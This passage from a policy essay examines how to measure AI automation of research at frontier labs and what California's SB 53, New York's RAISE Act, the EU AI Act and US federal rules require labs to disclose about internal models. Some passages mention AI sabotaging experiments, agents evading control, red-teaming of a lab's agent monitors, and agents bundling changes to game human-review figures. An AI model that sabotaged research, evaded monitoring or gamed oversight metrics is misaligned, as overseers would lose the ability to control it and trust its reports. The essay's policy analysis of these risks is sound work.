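The measurement may also be faulty. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a piece of code is 30. If the code is divided into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.30 per token. If it is divided into 80 longer tokens, the loss is 0.375 per token, although the model predicts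 the code just as well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later acceleration look too large.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat, which fits gw's explanation. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the curves directly.

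OpenAI's loss data show progress speeding up in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break. METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this in an unfinished research note of 5 December. Besides loss, models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason step by step, and this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have improved loss in some years and this skill in others, so that its benchmark scores rose fairly steadily.

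### Compute efficiency as a third measure

Compute efficiency is the capability a lab gets from a given amount of training compute. If a new method reaches the same loss or benchmark scores with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. This measure comes closest to isolating what research contributes, because a lab can also get a better model just by using more chips.

METR's findings imply that Anthropic's compute efficiency has risen faster than before, since its models improved faster while its training compute grew more slowly. To see how large the change might be, suppose training compute and efficiency each used to triple every year, so that their product, called effective compute, grew ninefold. Suppose also that each ninefold increase raises capability by the same amount. Doubling the pace of improvement would then require effective compute to grow 81-fold a year (9 × 9). If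 training compute still tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in a year, as much as it used to grow in three. If training compute only doubled, efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold.

The multiples are invented, but whenever computing grows no faster than before, research has to speed up by more than capability gains do. If capabilities improve twice as fast, for example, the part of progress due to research could have tripled.

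This calculation has the same weakness as the one for total factor productivity, because any input it leaves out ends up in the remainder. A lab may train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and the small model will look very efficient if nobody counts the computing that went into the large one. Models may also score better because they use more computing to answer each question. If Anthropic adopted a training method that OpenAI already had, Anthropic's efficiency would jump without any increase in its researchers' output.

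A lab could measure efficiency more directly by training some small models with last year's methods and others with this year's, then comparing how much computing each group needs to reach the same loss. Davidson points out that some improvements may only work, or only be discoverable, at a large scale. A comparison of small models would miss those.

There is very little public evidence on compute efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who says efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Outsiders can make rough estimates for released models, but they usually have to guess how much compute was used in training. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

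## What must labs tell governments, and what would close the gap?

METR could analyse Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic agreed to share its records. A government can require a lab to report, and California, New York and the European Union now have laws that cover at least some use of unreleased models. But these laws mainly concern the harm a model might cause, so a lab could automate most of its research and comply with all of them without reporting how much of the work AI does.

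### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can meet this definition even if its developer never releases it.

Most of the public reporting depends on release, however. A lab has to publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control that injures someone, even if the model was only in internal use. Two further duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. They must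 publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the framework has to cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

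The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it would also exempt a well-funded lab that sold nothing and used its models only for research. That lab would not have to give the state any summaries, however capable its models were.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report every year from 2027, but a California Legislature analysis describes it as covering safety incidents, not the summaries.

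Even officials who read the summaries may learn little about automated research. California law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Suppose a lab's agents do 90% of its research, and the lab concludes that none of these incidents is likely. The lab can report a low risk in its summary and leave out the 90% figure. A careful assessor would probably include it, because more agents have more opportunities to evade control, but the law doesn't require it.

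SB 53 can also cover automated research through the frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all address automated research in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, has a threshold for models that, compared with 2024, help as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a threshold binds a lab under SB 53 only if the lab includes it in the framework it publishes under the law. OpenAI's document for this purpose is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the European code of practice. Even a binding threshold shows only whether a model has reached a level the lab chose.

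The penalties are small. The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature, and Anthropic earned $1 million roughly every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The law also prohibits labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That rule probably deters outright lies but not vague summaries.

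### New York's RAISE Act

Kwon and Casper describe New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law in December 2025, as nearly identical to SB 53 in how it treats internal use. Large developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of risk assessments, but public reporting still depends on a model's release.

Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register. They must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. Officials can therefore see which labs should be reporting, but not which models those labs have in-house. New York also gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But New York's RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate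 at least partly in the state, and Kwon and Casper find no whistleblower protections in it like those in California's SB 53.

Both laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. Both also let the lab decide which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Suppose a lab discloses only changes that improve a model by at least 5%, and its main research model improves by 4% a week. After 13 weeks, the model is about 67% better (1.04^13 ≈ 1.67), but the lab has disclosed none of the weekly changes.

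### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system, which is a model with the tools and connections that make it usable. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and apply once a company places a model on the European market. They appear to exclude a model that only a lab's staff use.

But the Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Under one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the legal text), if a company builds its own model into such a system, the model should count as placed on the market. A research agent needs tools and access to the lab's computers, so Kwon and Casper think most models that labs use in-house would fall under the Act. They also think its exemption for scientific research would not protect a lab that uses AI to develop commercial models. Their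 reading seems reasonable but remains untested. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, points out that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. For models that pose systemic risk, the code comes closer than either state law to requiring information about automated research. It requires a lab's report on a model to describe the model's use, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

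Such a description wouldn't measure how much of the work AI does, though, because a lab could truthfully write that it uses a model to write code and run experiments both before and after its agents take over most of the work. The report also goes to the regulator, and Kwon and Casper say a lab must submit it only when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, they expect officials to receive mainly a high-level account of the lab's safety procedures. This seems to conflict with their other argument, since a model that counts as placed on the market should presumably need a full report. Until regulators or courts settle the point, it will be unclear what a lab must report about an unreleased model.

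### Federal law in the United States

The US federal government briefly required AI companies to report on models before releasing them. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies that trained or planned to train models using more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would have shown officials that a powerful unreleased model existed, but not how much research the model did.

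Congress has not replaced it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) if the Department of Energy asks for them. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A lab that kept its model in-house could ignore the request without breaching the ban.

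OpenAI calls for mandatory national requirements and says there are now several serious proposals for frontier safety legislation. For now, labs cooperate with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates their models, largely under voluntary agreements.

| Law or bill | What triggers the main duty | Unreleased models | Who sees the internal information | Automated research |
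|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Yes, through risk summaries | California officials | Only if the lab treats it as a risk |
| RAISE Act | Large developer with a frontier model in New York | Yes, through risk summaries | New York officials | Only if the lab treats it as a risk |
| EU AI Act and code | Placing a model on the market | Probably, but untested | European regulators | A description, usually at release |
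| 2023 order (revoked) | Training or planning to train a model above 10^26 operations | Yes | Commerce Department | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developing an advanced model | Yes, but with weak enforcement | Department of Energy | Only if officials request the right records |

### What researchers and OpenAI propose

Toner and colleagues conclude that existing transparency laws do little to reveal how far labs have automated research. Their report comes from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, with people from labs, government, universities and nonprofits. The participants ranked possible indicators by usefulness and ease of collection. Measurements of research progress did well on both, as did researchers' own impressions. The size and difficulty of the tasks that labs hand to AI would be especially valuable,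 but harder to collect. The gap between a lab's best in-house model and its best public one would be easy to report. The participants did not agree on which disclosures should be mandatory or public.

Chan and colleagues recommend that labs report to governments confidentially, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. They name four promising measures, including the division of computing power, the capital share of research spending, and the number and severity of incidents in which AI tries to subvert a lab's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment.

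The remaining measure is AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Each time a lab approved a large training run or divided computing power among its teams, the staff responsible would record what AI had contributed, for example whether it suggested the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. This would fill a gap in the records that labs publish now, since it is hard to tell from token counts who makes the decisions. However, staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and Chan and colleagues consider the answers highly sensitive because they would reveal strategy.

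Charnock and colleagues mainly want evidence that internal use is safe, so their list also covers safeguards and staff rules. They define an internally deployed model by what it does, and include models that customers can buy if the lab also uses them for research, training data or core infrastructure. This improves on definitions that cover only models exclusive to the lab, under which a lab that ran all of its research on a model already on sale would have nothing to report.

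They recommend that labs first report four things: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how in-house models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, publishing a general version and giving more detail to regulators or trusted evaluators. Only the items on capability and human review would provide much information about automation. The share of computing that goes to in-house models is on the longer list but not among the four priorities.

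OpenAI goes furthest on publication, writing in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, explains how this might work. Labs would publish reports on how they track this progress and share measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements. The plan leaves the choice of measurements to CAISI, so it is less concrete than the researchers' proposals.

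OpenAI's plan also has some gaps for unreleased models. The compulsory government test would come before public release, and labs would have to report safety incidents involving "deployed" models. If "deployed" has the same meaning as in California, an incident with an in-house research agent might not count. The periodic assessments are supposed to cover internal use, but they depend on methods and assessors that mostly do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly argues that the plan's most important requirements, including comparable reports, have prerequisites that OpenAI does not state.

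OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. It says the framework should build on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Congress could keep the override and weaken the rest of the framework. California and New York would then lose their quarterly summaries before anything better replaced them.

### Are the objections to disclosure convincing?

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. How a lab divides its computing power shows where it expects progress, and a description of how it uses agents might help a competitor copy them. Kwon and Casper accept this but point out that regulators of nuclear power and medicines already handle commercially sensitive information. Confidential reporting is therefore a good solution for governments, but the public would learn little from it.

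Industry totals only partly solve this. With so few labs, each could subtract its own figure from the total to estimate its rivals' use, which is the same problem the Census Bureau's suppression rules are meant to prevent. Totals can also hide a sharp increase at a single lab. If three labs use 50, 30 and 20 units of computing for internal inference, the total rises from 100 to 150 whether all three increase their use by half or only the largest doubles its use. Publishing each lab's growth as an index, with the first quarter set to 100, would be more informative and would not reveal how many chips the lab has.

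Rivals could still learn from the index how fast a lab was automating. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a lab might speed up its own automation after seeing a competitor shift computing power towards in-house models. OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could make competition worse. Both effects are plausible, because the real figures might lead a lab that wrongly believes it is behind to slow down, and a lab that is behind to hurry. Delaying publication by a few months would reduce the danger but also give the public less warning. The danger is a good reason to give officials the figures before everyone else, but a weak reason to withhold the figures from officials.

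Officials can leak data too, or lose it to foreign spies. A reader commenting on Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* complains that calls for transparency rarely explain how to prevent this. SB 53 at least requires the state to restrict the summaries to staff who need them. A short list of quarterly figures would also be much less useful to a thief than the code or model weights that the Risk Evaluation Act would let officials request.

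The burden on labs seems the least serious objection. Labs already track their computing use to control costs, and OpenAI has voluntarily published much of the relevant data on its agents. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the burden to come at the start, when a lab lists its in-house models and sets up procedures, although they did not estimate its size. Reporting after every significant change could become a nuisance, since research models change constantly. A fixed quarterly form would be simpler.

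A bigger problem is that labs can game the measures. Suppose a lab has to report how many changes to its training process a person reviews. Agents make 1,000 changes in a quarter and people review 400 of them, or 40%. If the agents bundle the 600 unreviewed changes into 100 larger ones, the reported share rises to 80% with no extra review. People might also approve changes without reading them properly. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because manipulating them all consistently is harder. For instance, if a lab reports more human review, its researchers should also be spending more time reviewing. But a lab that chooses its own definitions can still make most figures look better.

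Officials may also be unable to interpret accurate figures. The California office that receives the summaries mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Even specialists disagree about what the figures mean, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve this, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Some may see rising automation as the start of explosive progress, while others expect the remaining human work to hold progress back. Chan and colleagues add that automating the last bottleneck could greatly speed up a lab's research while barely changing the reported figures.

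This objection is right about single numbers, but it is a reason to start early, because officials need several years of earlier data to judge whether a jump is unusual. The figures would also let forecasters make predictions that can be checked, which is difficult while each lab decides what to publish.

Labs already share information with officials informally, and workshop participants with government experience warned that a legal duty might lead the labs' lawyers to limit them to sharing only what the law requires. That could well happen, but voluntary disclosure has often been unreliable. In 2025, according to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report. A short list of mandatory disclosures could leave room for informal conversations about everything else.

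### Who could check the figures?

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the present system to a law requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditors. Investors could read the number but would have no good reason to trust it. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Even the audits in the earlier version would have checked whether a lab followed its own safety procedures, not whether its research had sped up.

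The table compares what officials could verify from a lab's own reports, from outside assessors the lab admits, and from records the law requires it to provide.

| What officials want to know | Lab's own report | Assessor with access | Compelled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lab have a much better unreleased model? | Only if the lab mentions it | Usually, if access is broad | Yes, with penalties for omission |
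| How much computing do its agents use? | Can check only for consistency | Can trace figures to the logs | Can trace figures to the logs |
| Do people still make the main decisions? | Must trust the description | Can interview staff and sample decisions | Only if the lab has to keep such records |
| Is research faster? | Must trust the calculation | Can redo the calculation | Can redo it with expert staff |

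Self-reports are most useful when officials can compare them with other evidence. A lab that reported little research computing but listed large research spending in its accounts would have to explain the difference. Once a lab releases a model, officials can also check the lab's earlier reports about it. Neither check works for a model that the lab never mentions.

Assessors with access can find things that a lab cannot report because it does not know them. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR has since published a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. This suggests that labs can admit outsiders without giving away their secrets. But an assessor sees only what the lab agrees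 to show, and Anthropic's redactions left readers unable to check much of METR's other assessment.

Legal powers can keep labs from refusing requests, but officials have to know what to request and from whom. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials can't get the facts that would show a law covers a lab until they know that it does. New York's register partly solves this problem. Officials also need the right kind of record. They could use a model's weights to test what it can do, but not to learn how many copies the lab ran last month or who chose the experiments. For that they would need logs, which a lab can provide only if it has kept them.

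The best arrangement is therefore probably a combination in which the law sets the definitions and requires labs to keep the records, and expert assessors with a legal right of access check those records. OpenAI's plan for certified assessors is fairly close to this, but *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* notes that OpenAI does not make clear what should happen if an evaluation finds a model too dangerous to deploy, and CAISI would have no power to block a release. This matters less for measuring research, because a reliable figure would be useful even if no action automatically followed from it.

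### Which few items would add most?

The most useful thing for a lab to report is probably the gap between its best in-house model and its best public one. Each quarter, the lab would report the date when staff first used its best model, and both models' scores on the same tests. Outsiders can't measure this gap from usage counts or tests of public models. Labs could report it easily because they test their models anyway. If the gap grew from two months to a year, outsiders would know that public releases had become a poor guide to the lab's progress.

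Figures on internal inference would add nearly as much, provided the lab also reported its total research computing and number of research staff. With all three, governments could distinguish labs that look identical in company filings.

Officials would also need a measure of research output, because the other figures could rise even if agents produced nothing of value. Compute efficiency is the best candidate. A lab could report it once or twice a year by comparing small models, but the figure is sensitive, so officials should probably see it before the public does.

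Finally, labs should report how many major research decisions AI made or recommended, and how often people changed its recommendations. This would be the hardest item to define and the easiest to game, so it needs outside checks more than the others. But it covers the part of research that people still mostly do, and no published series measures it.

Governments would learn much more from these figures together than separately. Suppose a lab's internal inference triples in a year while its research staff and its computing for experiments stay the same. If compute efficiency improves at its usual rate, the agents are doing more work but have not sped up the research. If efficiency improves twice as fast, and people now accept most of the agents' recommendations unchanged, automation is the most likely explanation. If the in-house model's lead over the public one also grows, much of the improvement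 has not yet reached customers.
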